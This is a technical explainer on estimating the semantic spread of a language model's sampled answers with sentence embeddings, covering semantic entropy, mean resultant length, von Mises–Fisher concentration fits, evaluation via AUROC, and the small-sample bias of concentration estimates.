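# Measuring semantic dispersion of model outputs in anisotropic embedding spaces

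## How the spread of a model's answers is measured with embeddings

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Semantic dispersion is how far apart those answers are in meaning. Researchers estimate it to flag questions a model is likely to get wrong and to check how consistently a model behaves. One common method passes each answer through an encoder, a second model that turns a text into a vector called its embedding, and then measures how widely the vectors spread. There are many formulas for that spread in the literature, several of which are the same measurement on different scales.

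### Asking the same question several times

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia four times and gets "Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "Australia's capital city is Canberra" and "It's Sydney". The first three answers mean the same thing, and the fourth differs. A user who saw only the fourth would have no sign that it was wrong.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "confabulations" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. Resampling exposes confabulations but not errors that the model repeats every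 time, such as a misconception learned from its training data.

Spread is evidence of uncertainty only if the frequency with which a model produces each meaning matches the credence it gives to that meaning. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that people who use sampling methods usually assume this without saying so. The randomness comes from the sampling procedure, and a user can raise or lower it through the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities. In their tests, which estimated confidence from 16 samples per question, rephrasing a question changed the estimate by an average of 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to drawing a fresh set of samples for each wording.

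### Semantic entropy, the rival method

Counting distinct strings would overstate the disagreement about Canberra, since three strings have the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings instead of strings. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible outcomes, which is 0 when one outcome has all the probability. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, for an entropy of 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33.

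To compute semantic entropy, the researcher first samples several answers to the same question. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, then compares the answers in the context of the question, and two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. Finally, the researcher adds up the probabilities within each group and takes the entropy over the groups. A discrete variant uses the share of answers in each group instead of the probabilities, so it also works when only the model's text is available. For the Canberra question, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, and the discrete semantic entropy is 0.56.

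The measured spread depends on the grouping, which puts two answers either in the same group or in different ones. Kuhn and colleagues checked the entailment model against 300 hand-labelled generations and found it right in 92.7% of cases on one dataset and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which it separated answers giving a full date from answers giving only the year, which made the answering model look uncertain when it was not.

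Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, list three more such pairs. In one pair, the first sentence says that mitochondria produce energy for cells and the second says that they provide energy to cells in the body. The entailment model rejects the match because of the extra words, although the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Three chosen pairs do not settle which tool is better, because an encoder can also place contradictory answers close together. For that reason, *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) uses both an entailment model and embedding similarity.

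*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by computing entropy over groups formed by clustering embeddings.

### Encoders and cosine similarity

Developers train sentence encoders so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors, called embeddings. The number of values in each embedding, its dimension d, is 384 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder in wide use, and 768 or 1,024 for larger ones. Most methods then divide each embedding by its length, which leaves only its direction. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) gives the usual reasons, including that the resulting similarity is bounded and does not depend on scale.

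The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle θ between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product, and the squared straight-line distance between them is 2 − 2 cos θ. Distances between unit vectors therefore contain the same information as their cosines.

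In the Canberra example, assume that the three paraphrases have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and that the Sydney answer has a cosine of 0.6 with each of them. These values are invented to make the arithmetic easy. A real encoder might well give "It's Sydney" a higher cosine with one of the paraphrases.

### The mean resultant length and two identities

Comparing answers in pairs takes six comparisons for four answers and 45 for ten. The mean resultant length, R̄, summarises the whole set in one number. Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Concentration Uncertainty*, compute it by adding the N unit embeddings and dividing the length of the sum by N. If all the embeddings point the same way, R̄ is 1. If they point in many directions, they partly cancel and R̄ is small.

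Write u₁, …, u_N for the embeddings and ū for their average, the centroid, so that R̄ is the length of ū. The squared distance of one answer from the centroid is

‖uᵢ − ū‖² = 1 − 2(uᵢ · ū) + R̄².

Averaged over all answers, uᵢ · ū becomes ū · ū, which is R̄². This gives the first identity:

mean squared distance from the centroid = 1 − 2R̄² + R̄² = 1 − R̄².

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, derive it in this way in their appendix.

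The second identity starts from the Gram matrix, the N by N table of cosines between answers. The squared length of the sum of the embeddings is N²R̄², and multiplying it out gives the total of all N² entries in that table. N of the entries lie on the diagonal and equal 1, because each answer has a cosine of 1 with itself. Subtracting them and dividing by the N(N − 1) entries that remain gives

mean cosine over distinct pairs = (N²R̄² − N) / (N(N − 1)) = (N·R̄² − 1) / (N − 1).

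In the Canberra example, three pairs have a cosine of 0.9 and three have 0.6, so the mean cosine is 4.5/6 = 0.75. The entries of the Gram matrix sum to 4 + 2 × 4.5 = 13, so R̄² = 13/16 = 0.8125 and R̄ is about 0.90. The second identity gives the same mean cosine, (4 × 0.8125 − 1)/3 = 0.75. The squared distance from the centroid is 0.1125 for each paraphrase and 0.4125 for the Sydney answer, with a mean of 0.1875.

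R̄ does not capture how the answers group by meaning. Four answers that all have a cosine of 0.75 with each other produce the same R̄ whether they are loose rewordings of one fact or four different claims. Discrete semantic entropy would be 0 in the first case and 1.39 in the second, if the entailment model grouped the answers correctly.

### Why many scores give the same ranking

To test an uncertainty score, researchers usually ask whether it is higher on questions that the model gets wrong. They compute the score from the sampled answers and judge correctness on a single answer, often a separate one drawn at low temperature. The standard summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect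 separation. Farquhar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning, averaged over 30 combinations of model and task with ten answers per question.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If two wrong answers score 0.40 and 0.25, and three right answers score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms changes every value but not the order, so the AUROC stays 5/6.

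Together with the two identities, this has a consequence for much of the literature. If N and the encoder are fixed, every score that rises steadily, or falls steadily, with R̄ puts the prompts in the same order and has the same AUROC, once all the scores run in the direction of uncertainty. At least five published scores are of this type:

| Score | In terms of R̄ | Canberra example |
|---|---|---|
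| Mean cosine over distinct pairs | (N·R̄² − 1)/(N − 1) | 0.75 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | N(1 − R̄²)/(N − 1) | 0.25 |
| EigenEmbed | 1 − R̄² | 0.1875 |
| Semantic Integrity | R̄ | 0.90 |
| Inverse concentration, 1/κ | falls as R̄ rises | depends on d |

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* uses the mean cosine as a consistency score. Semantic embedding uncertainty, from Grewal and colleagues, is 1 minus that mean. EigenEmbed is a baseline in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Semantic Integrity, from *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), is the average cosine between each answer and the centroid, which equals R̄ for unit embeddings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues fit a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the standard bell-shaped distribution of directions on a sphere, whose concentration κ depends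 only on R̄ and d. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) notes that comparing R̄ gives similar results to comparing fitted κ when the dimension is the same. In that case, the two measures produce exactly the same ranking.

In the earlier of two studies, Grewal and colleagues found that their score outperformed semantic entropy on every model and dataset they tried. In the later one, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that theirs did worse than semantic entropy in most of their text-only comparisons. Differences in set-up can explain this apparent conflict, but the formulas cannot, since they would rank the questions identically on the same embeddings. The earlier study used five answers per question and the later one ten, with different encoders, language models and sampling settings. Both marked answers using ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer,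 but the earlier study required a value above 0.3 and the later one only 0.1.

Keeping N and the encoder fixed matters in practice. With one model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Nguyen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.604 for EigenEmbed with five answers, 0.662 with ten and 0.636 with forty. Larger encoders lowered the AUROC of the methods they compared by 1.4 to 2.1 points on the same questions. Some of these differences may be noise, because their version of GPQA has only 198 questions.

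Scores that are not functions of R̄ can rank sets of answers differently. One such score is the lowest pairwise cosine, which is 0.6 for the Canberra answers and 0.75 for the four evenly spaced ones, although R̄ is the same for both sets. Weighting each answer by its probability also breaks the equivalence.

### Ranking prompts, applying a threshold, comparing models

Two scores with the same AUROC are interchangeable for ranking prompts, for example to send the most uncertain tenth of questions to a human reviewer, because only the order matters. A score that ranks one set of questions well may rank another poorly. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores on four datasets and three models and found that the link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. When they kept the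 model and changed the dataset, the scores ranked in a nearly unrelated order, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none) between 0.09 and 0.13.

A system that withholds every answer with a mean cosine below 0.8 relies on the score's value, not just its ranking of answers, and AUROC doesn't show where to set the cut-off. A calibrated score can also rank answers poorly. Matta and colleagues point out that a score that always equals the model's overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers, but its AUROC is 0.5.

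Cut-offs also transfer poorly between models. Raveendran and colleagues tuned a limit on the average distance between the answers in a cluster and the cluster's central answer. With the same encoder, the limit averaged 0.11 for one language model and 0.23 for another. Their method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings, but it was tuned on answers already marked right or wrong, which semantic entropy does not need.

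Describing consistency with a word such as "moderate" also implies a threshold. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran one prompt eight times on the same paper, found a mean cosine similarity of 0.664 and called the consistency moderate. Whether that label is right depends on how similar the encoder rates unrelated answers. The study's comparison between kinds of question is more reliable because the encoder and the number of runs were the same for all of them. Descriptive questions averaged 0.750, and questions that asked for a justification scored lower.

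Comparing models or studies is the most demanding use, because everything that affects the scale has to match. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) takes 30 answers per prompt and rescales cosines from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1. On that scale, the "moderate" 0.664 would be 0.832. R̄ also changes with the number of answers. A mean cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an R̄² of 0.8125 with four answers and 0.775 with ten.

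Sampling settings can differ even within a single study. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) compares four GPT models on 100 replies per message at a temperature of 0.7, but not all four offered that setting. Shared formatting is another problem, because recurring text can raise cosine similarities even when the answers don't agree in content. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* checked for this by removing the recurring field names from its structured answers before encoding them, and the measured gain in consistency remained.

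The encoder's effect is harder to correct for. An embedding space is anisotropic when its vectors are spread unevenly across directions. In the extreme case, they all lie in a narrow cone. Unrelated texts then have a cosine similarity well above 0, so a mean cosine similarity of 0.75 may indicate close agreement under one encoder and very little under another.

One proposed remedy is whitening. It subtracts the mean embedding of a reference set of texts from every embedding, then applies a linear map that makes the dimensions of the reference embeddings uncorrelated and equal in variance. This changes the angles between the answers, so unlike rescaling R̄, it can reorder the prompts and change the AUROC.

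## Directional Concentration Uncertainty: fitting one parameter to ten answers

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced Directional Concentration Uncertainty in February 2026. For each question, they sample ten answers from a model with the same prompt and settings and embed them as unit vectors. They treat these vectors as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, estimate its concentration, κ, and report 1/κ as the uncertainty.

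The method doesn't use an entailment model or sort answers into groups. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that entailment works for short factual answers but fails on longer, more complex text, whereas an embedding method can handle any type of data that has a good encoder, including images and audio.

### The distribution and its fit

The von Mises–Fisher distribution gives a unit vector z in d dimensions the density

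p(z | μ, κ) = C_d(κ) · exp(κ μ·z), with C_d(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / ((2π)^(d/2) · I_(d/2−1)(κ)).

Here μ is the mean direction, also of length 1, and μ·z is the cosine between the answer and that direction. Every direction is equally likely at κ = 0, and the density concentrates around μ as κ grows. The factor C_d(κ) makes the total probability 1. It contains I, the modified Bessel function of the first kind, which standard numerical software can compute.

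Maximum likelihood picks the μ and κ under which the observed embeddings are most probable. If R is the sum of the N embeddings, the log-likelihood is

N log C_d(κ) + κ μ·R.

For any positive κ, this is largest when μ points along R, which makes μ·R equal to N·R̄. Setting the derivative with respect to κ to zero then leaves one equation:

A_d(κ) = R̄, where A_d(κ) = I_(d/2)(κ) / I_(d/2−1)(κ).

A_d(κ) is the expected cosine between μ and a random draw from the distribution. The fitted κ is therefore the value that makes this expectation equal the average cosine between the answers and their mean direction.

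No simple formula solves the equation for κ. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use Newton's method, which follows the slope of the function towards the solution, and switch to bisection if that fails, as it can when R̄ is close to 0 or 1. Kasarapu and Allison (2015), in *Minimum message length estimation of mixtures of multivariate Gaussian and von Mises-Fisher*, give a widely used shortcut, which they credit to Banerjee and colleagues:

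κ ≈ R̄(d − R̄²) / (1 − R̄²).

They also show that the exact solution lies between R̄(d − 2)/(1 − R̄²) and R̄d/(1 − R̄²). The shortcut always falls between the same bounds. With 1,024 dimensions the bounds are only 0.2% apart, so the shortcut is accurate enough for practical purposes.

For the four Canberra answers, R̄² was 0.8125. With a 1,024-dimensional encoder, κ is about 4,919 and the uncertainty score is about 0.0002. With 384 dimensions and the same cosines, κ is about 1,842, so κ values from encoders with different dimensions are not comparable. Kasarapu and Allison note that the usual estimates of κ are unreliable in small samples, especially in high dimensions.

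### Why the fit does not change the ranking

The slope of A_d at any κ equals the variance of the cosine between μ and a random draw. This variance is positive, so A_d increases with κ, and a larger R̄ always gives a larger κ. 1/κ therefore ranks questions exactly as the mean-cosine score of Grewal and colleagues does.

Even the spacing of the scores hardly changes in practice. Taking the reciprocal of the shortcut gives 1/κ ≈ (1 − R̄²)/(R̄(d − R̄²)). The text experiments use the encoder e5-large-v2, which gives even unrelated texts high cosines. This keeps R̄ near 1, where the expression is close to (1 − R̄²)/d, so the score is roughly the mean squared distance from the centroid divided by the number of dimensions.

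Ranking questions doesn't require the Bessel functions, which are also awkward to compute. At 1,024 dimensions and κ = 4,919, I is far too large for double-precision arithmetic, so a program has to work with logarithms or rescaled versions.

### The experiment

Chattopadhyay and colleagues sampled 300 questions from each of three text datasets. TriviaQA has trivia questions, SQuAD has questions about a supplied passage, and NQ-Open has real search queries. Three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered these questions. Another 150 questions, each with an image, came from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test. Two models that accept images answered them, and CLIP, an encoder trained on images and text, embedded the written answers.

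Semantic entropy was the only rival score. The table gives AUROC with 95% margins from resampling the questions.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUROC of 1/κ | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.40 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Falcon | 0.56 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| SQuAD | LLaMA-2 | 0.91 | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.10 |
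| SQuAD | Mistral | 0.87 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 |
| SQuAD | Falcon | 0.82 | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.08 |
| NQ-Open | LLaMA-2 | 0.18 | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.08 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.08 | 0.58 ± 0.08 |
| NQ-Open | Falcon | 0.31 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| ScienceQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.56 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| ScienceQA | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |

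Semantic entropy has the higher AUROC in six of the nine text comparisons and averages 0.69 over all nine, against 0.66 for Directional Concentration Uncertainty. The error margins overlap in every comparison. They are widest for LLaMA-2 on SQuAD, where the AUROC depends on only about 27 wrong answers out of 300.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that these differences fall within the confidence intervals, but a paragraph later they call them robust and not the product of sampling noise. Because both scores come from the same questions, overlapping confidence intervals don't show whether sampling noise explains the differences. A better test is to resample the questions and compute the difference between the two scores each time.

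On ScienceQA, the new score performs best for both models, but only its LLaVA result is clearly better than guessing, because the other three intervals include 0.5. That result is also the paper's best evidence for its claim that embeddings carry over to harder tasks, so how the experiment marked those answers matters a lot.

### How the experiment marked answers right or wrong

For the text datasets, Chattopadhyay and colleagues marked the first of the ten answers as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeded 0.1. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n).

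A threshold of 0.1 is very lenient for short answers. If the reference is "the Nile" and the model writes "The longest river in Africa is the Congo", the texts share one word, "the", and contain ten words in total, so the score is 0.2 and the wrong answer passes. It would fail at the 0.3 threshold that Grewal and colleagues used. The 0.1 threshold can be too strict for long answers. If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of 19 words or more scores at most 0.1 and fails.

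The label thus depends partly on length, which can also affect the distance between embeddings. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proved that when a score and a correctness label share a bias, the AUROC ranking shifts systematically. It confirmed the effect with seven ways of marking answers and found that language-model judges were the least biased by length. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language* (2025) found that ROUGE labels disagree substantially with such judges, and showed that a hand-picked marking rule can move a method up the ranking.

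On ScienceQA the score and the label overlap more directly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues embedded the ten answers with CLIP to compute κ, then used CLIP again to decide which option the first answer had chosen, taking the one with the highest cosine similarity to it. If CLIP handles some kinds of answer badly, the error can enter both the uncertainty and the label. The prompt makes such errors more likely because it required the model to state its choice, explain it and contrast it with the wrong options, so the text being matched also discusses options the model rejected.

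That prompt probably hurts semantic entropy as well. Two long explanations seldom entail each other in full, even when they support the same option. If each of the ten answers to every question formed its own group, the discrete entropy would always be log 10, or 2.30, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The measured AUROCs are 0.51 and 0.52. The experiment didn't include a natural baseline for a multiple-choice test, which is the share of the ten answers that give the same option.

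### Tests on newer models

Any test of the mean cosine also tests this method's ranking. Wang and Zhang (2026) ran such a test in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. They used five answers per question and four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and had a language model judge correctness. Over twelve pairings of model and dataset, Grewal and colleagues' score averaged an AUROC of 0.765 and semantic entropy averaged 0.761. Each had the higher AUROC in six pairings.

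The best sampling-based methods in that comparison scored about 0.78, and they used the entailment model's probabilities directly instead of grouping answers. Wang and Zhang suggest this is because answers that are close together in embedding space can still conflict on a name, a date or a quantity.

The ScienceQA advantage has not carried over well to other image questions. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) scored each question by the average distance of six answers from their centroid, a measure closely related to 1 − R̄². With answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, this gave an AUROC of 0.617 on visual questions, compared with 0.721 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy also scored higher on both sets of questions that combined images and sound.

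On audio questions the order reversed, with the distances scoring 0.665 and semantic entropy 0.447. A value below 0.5 means the model's answers tended to agree more on the questions it got wrong. Ghinassi and colleagues grouped answers with a language model instead of an entailment model, which may explain why semantic entropy did much better on their visual questions than on ScienceQA.

### One cluster or several

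A von Mises–Fisher distribution has a single centre, and its density falls off equally in every direction around it. Answers to a hard question often don't fit this shape. For example, a model may give each of two dates about half the time.

In an invented example, ten answers fall into two camps of five, with a cosine of 0.95 between answers in the same camp and 0.68 between answers in different camps. There are 20 pairs within the camps and 25 across them, so the mean cosine is (20 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.68)/45 = 0.8. In a second set of ten answers, every pair has a cosine of 0.8. Both sets have R̄² = 0.82 and, with 1,024 dimensions, a κ of about 5,150. The discrete semantic entropy would be 0.69 for the two camps and 2.30 for the second set, if its ten answers all made different claims.

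For the two camps, the fitted distribution is densest between them, where there are no answers. The likelihood of the fit doesn't reveal this, because it also depends on the embeddings only through R̄, but the individual cosines do. In 1,024 dimensions, nearly all pairwise cosines between draws from a distribution with this κ lie within about 0.02 of their average, so values of 0.95 and 0.68 in the same set rule the model out.

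*FUSE* (2026), which measures uncertainty in models that take images and text, defends the assumption of a single cluster. It argues that training teaches LLaVA-style models to give one standard answer per input, so several distinct meanings are neither common nor realistic. That may well hold for most questions, but an uncertainty score has to detect the exceptions, such as Farquhar and colleagues' example of a model alternating between two protein variants. The distribution in *FUSE* is also more flexible than the von Mises–Fisher because it is a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) that can be wider in some directions than in others.

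### What a fitted model could still add

A fitted distribution has an entropy, and entropies from different fits can be added. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, use this to separate two sources of uncertainty in video generation. They have a language model write ten detailed versions of a vague prompt, generate ten videos from each version, and fit von Mises–Fisher distributions to the embeddings of the prompts and of the videos. They use the entropy of the prompts to measure how vague the request is, and the average entropy of the videos to measure the video model's lack of knowledge. Mean cosine doesn't provide a comparable unit for adding the two.

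The sum is the joint entropy of the prompt and video. It equals the entropy of the video alone only if the entropy of the prompt given the video is zero. For a single question with a fixed encoder, the entropy falls steadily as κ rises, so it again gives the same ranking.

A mixture, which is a weighted sum of distributions with different centres, would address the problem of the two camps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) uses a mixture to explain its own score, dividing the total spread into spread within each meaning and spread between meanings. The spread between meanings is the part that should grow when a model confabulates.

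A mixture is hard to fit to ten points. Splitting the two camps raises R̄² from 0.82 for the whole set to 0.96 within each camp. But splitting the even scatter into two arbitrary halves also raises it, from 0.82 to 0.84, because each half gets its own centre. In 1,024 dimensions, every extra centre adds 1,023 free parameters, so a better fit alone is no evidence of a second meaning. Kasarapu and Allison add a penalty to each model for the information needed to state its parameters, and they split, merge or delete components only when the total score falls.

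A lone dissenting answer causes another problem, because a component that covers only "It's Sydney" has an R̄ of 1, which lets its κ and the likelihood grow without limit. *MSD-Score* (2026), which fits von Mises–Fisher mixtures to the pieces of an image and the words of its caption, gives all components the same κ. Doing the same here would prevent one answer from dominating the fit, but it would assume that every meaning is equally tightly clustered.

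## Why concentration estimated from few answers comes out too high

R̄ includes each embedding's cosine with itself, which is always 1, so a single answer has an R̄ of 1 however unsure the model is. With ten answers, these self-comparisons make up a smaller part of R̄ but still push it up. Any κ computed from R̄ is therefore also too high, which makes the model look more certain than it is.

To find the size of the error, let A be the true mean resultant length. This is the length of the average embedding over every answer the model could give, weighted by probability, and R̄ estimates it from N answers. R̄² is the average of the N² entries in the Gram matrix, and the N entries on its diagonal equal 1. Each of the other N(N − 1) entries compares two independent answers, so its expected value is the dot product of the average embedding with itself, which is A². Averaging all the entries gives

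E[R̄²] = (N + N(N − 1)A²) / N² = A² + (1 − A²)/N,

where E stands for the average over many repeated samples. The excess, (1 − A²)/N, is zero if the model always gives the same answer and largest if its answers point in all directions.

### The size of the error in κ

If the answers follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, A determines the true κ. The table below gives the κ values obtained by substituting E[R̄²] into the shortcut formula for a 1,024-dimensional encoder. With so many dimensions, R̄ varies little between samples, so the average fitted κ is close to these values.

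| A² | True κ | Fitted κ, ten answers | Fitted κ, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 360 | 570 |
| 0.25 | 680 | 860 | 1,080 |
| 0.75 | 3,540 | 4,000 | 4,580 |
| 0.90 | 9,710 | 10,840 | 12,270 |

Ten directions drawn completely at random therefore produce a fitted κ of about 360, although the true value is 0. At A² = 0.75, the fitted κ is 13% too high with ten answers and 29% too high with five. In high dimensions, the ratio of fitted to true κ is roughly

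(N / (N − 1)) · √E[R̄²] / A.

As the answers get closer together, the ratio approaches N/(N − 1), an overestimate of 11% for ten answers and 25% for five.

Simulations by Kasarapu and Allison agree with these formulas. They drew 1,000 samples of ten vectors in 1,000 dimensions at each of several values of κ. The maximum likelihood estimate averaged about 352 when the true κ was 10, with a standard deviation of only 9, and about 370 when the true κ was 100. A tenfold increase in concentration raised the estimate by only 5%, and the small standard deviation did not reveal the bias.

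### Corrections to the fitted value

Jabbar, Jiang and Popov (2026) recount in *Unbiased estimation of squared concentration in the Fisher-von Mises-Langevin distribution* that Best and Fisher published corrections for two and three dimensions in 1981, and that Tanabe and colleagues extended them to higher dimensions in 2007. According to an R function's documentation on the site Quantargo, Best and Fisher suggest their correction for fewer than 16 observations. The correction is off by default in that function.

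The extended correction subtracts the part of the bias that is proportional to 1/N, which, from the ratio above, is roughly κ(1 + A²)/(2NA²) in high dimensions. A researcher doesn't know A or κ, so they use the fitted values instead. The correction works when the bias is already modest. In the example with A² = 0.75 and ten answers, it subtracts about 460 from 4,000 and gives almost exactly the true κ. For random directions, it only reduces the estimate from 360 to about 160.

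Kasarapu and Allison take a different approach, called minimum message length. They choose the κ that gives the shortest total description of the parameters and the data, so κ has to justify the cost of stating it. Their equation has no simple solution, and they approximate it with two steps of either Newton's method or Halley's method, which also uses the curvature of the function. With ten vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the average absolute errors were:

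| True κ | Maximum likelihood | Message length, Newton | Message length, Halley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 342 | 342 | 139 |
| 100 | 270 | 270 | 165 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 123 | 122 |

Newton's and Halley's methods solve the same equation, so their different errors in the first two rows mean that at least one had not reached a solution. In the last row the methods agree, but the estimate is now too low. Solving the equation at the expected R̄ gives a κ of about 878.

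The method works better when κ is much larger than the number of dimensions. With ten vectors in 100 dimensions and a true κ of 1,000, it cut the bias from about 121 to under 5. For the 1,024-dimensional example with A² = 0.75, two Newton steps give a κ of about 3,470, 2% too low. The correction is therefore reasonable for answers that mostly agree, but not for answers that scatter widely.

Kasarapu and Allison didn't test the correction by Tanabe and colleagues. The Tanabe column in their tables shows results for a fast solver for the maximum likelihood equation, which comes from the same 2007 paper as the correction. Baricz repaired the proof behind that solver in *Remarks on a Parameter Estimation for von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (2013).

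### Why no estimator of κ can be unbiased

Jabbar and colleagues proved that no correction can remove the bias completely. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value, whatever that value is. They showed that this average is always a smooth function of a particular kind, and that κ is not such a function.

Suppose that some estimator has an average of g(κ) for every mean direction μ and every κ. The proof goes as follows:

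1. Replace the estimator by its average over all rotations of the data. This leaves g(κ) unchanged, because g doesn't depend on the mean direction.
2. Combine the two parameters into one vector, η = κμ, which has length κ. The density of the sample depends on η only through exp(η·R), where R is the sum of the N embeddings. R is never longer than N, which is enough to show that the estimator's average is an analytic function of η, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, including η = 0.
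3. Follow a straight line through η = 0, with position t along it. Rotating the line by half a turn swaps t and −t without changing the average, so the power series in t contains only even powers. The average is therefore an analytic function of t², which is κ².
4. If the estimator were unbiased for κ, then κ = √(κ²) would have to be analytic in κ². The slope of √s is 1/(2√s), which becomes infinite at s = 0, so this is impossible.

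Along the line, κ equals |t|, which has a sharp corner at 0. The average of an estimator, as a function of t, can't have corners.

The result holds for any number of answers and dimensions. It also rules out an unbiased estimator of 1/κ, the score in Directional Concentration Uncertainty, and of A, since A changes sign with κ when extended to negative κ. But the theorem doesn't put a lower limit on the bias, and an estimator can come very close to the true κ over the range that matters in practice, as the corrections above do in some cases.

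### Estimating κ² instead

The proof leaves room for unbiased estimators of functions that are analytic in κ², including κ² itself. Jabbar and colleagues write κ² as a power series in A²:

κ² = c₁A² + c₂A⁴ + c₃A⁶ + …

The coefficients depend only on the number of dimensions, and c₁ is d². Each power of A² has an unbiased estimator made from cosines. The cosine between two different answers averages A². For A⁴, the estimator uses four different answers, multiplies the cosine of the first two by the cosine of the other two, and averages this product over all such choices. Estimating A to the power 2ℓ requires 2ℓ different answers, because reusing one would bring back the self-comparison that causes the bias.

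Ten answers therefore allow only five terms, and the estimator is unbiased for their sum, which is smaller than κ². The paper leaves open whether any estimator is unbiased for the full series. It also offers a randomised version with up to 50 terms, but when there are few answers, this version has to reuse some answers in the higher terms and is no longer strictly unbiased.

### How the estimator performed

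Jabbar and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 2, 25 and 100 dimensions and κ² equal to 1, 25 and 100, repeating each test 1,000 times. The table shows some of their results for d = 2, κ² = 1 and N = 20, as percentages of the true κ².

| Method | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, squared | +40% | 101% |
| Tanabe correction, squared | +31% | 92% |
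| κ from the mean cosine, squared | +13% | 93% |
| Five-term series | +1% | 90% |
| (d·R̄)² | −5% | 47% |

The series removed the bias but very little of the sampling noise. The crude approximation (d·R̄)² had a small bias and half the spread, so its typical error was much lower. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because the average of a squared estimate exceeds the square of its average by the estimate's variance. The usual large-sample formula gives a variance of about 0.14 for the estimate of κ here, so even an unbiased estimate, if one existed, would be about 14% too high on average after squaring.

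With κ² = 1, the two versions of the series were the only methods whose average error stayed within 100% of the true value in 25 dimensions, and every method did poorly in 100 dimensions. When Jabbar and colleagues tried κ² = 0.01, every estimator was extremely unstable, even in two dimensions, because the directions are so close to uniform that a small sample contains almost no information about κ.

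At the other extreme, with two dimensions and κ² = 100, A² is about 0.90, and the five-term series did poorly because it had too few terms. This is a concern for language models because their answers often have similarly high cosines.

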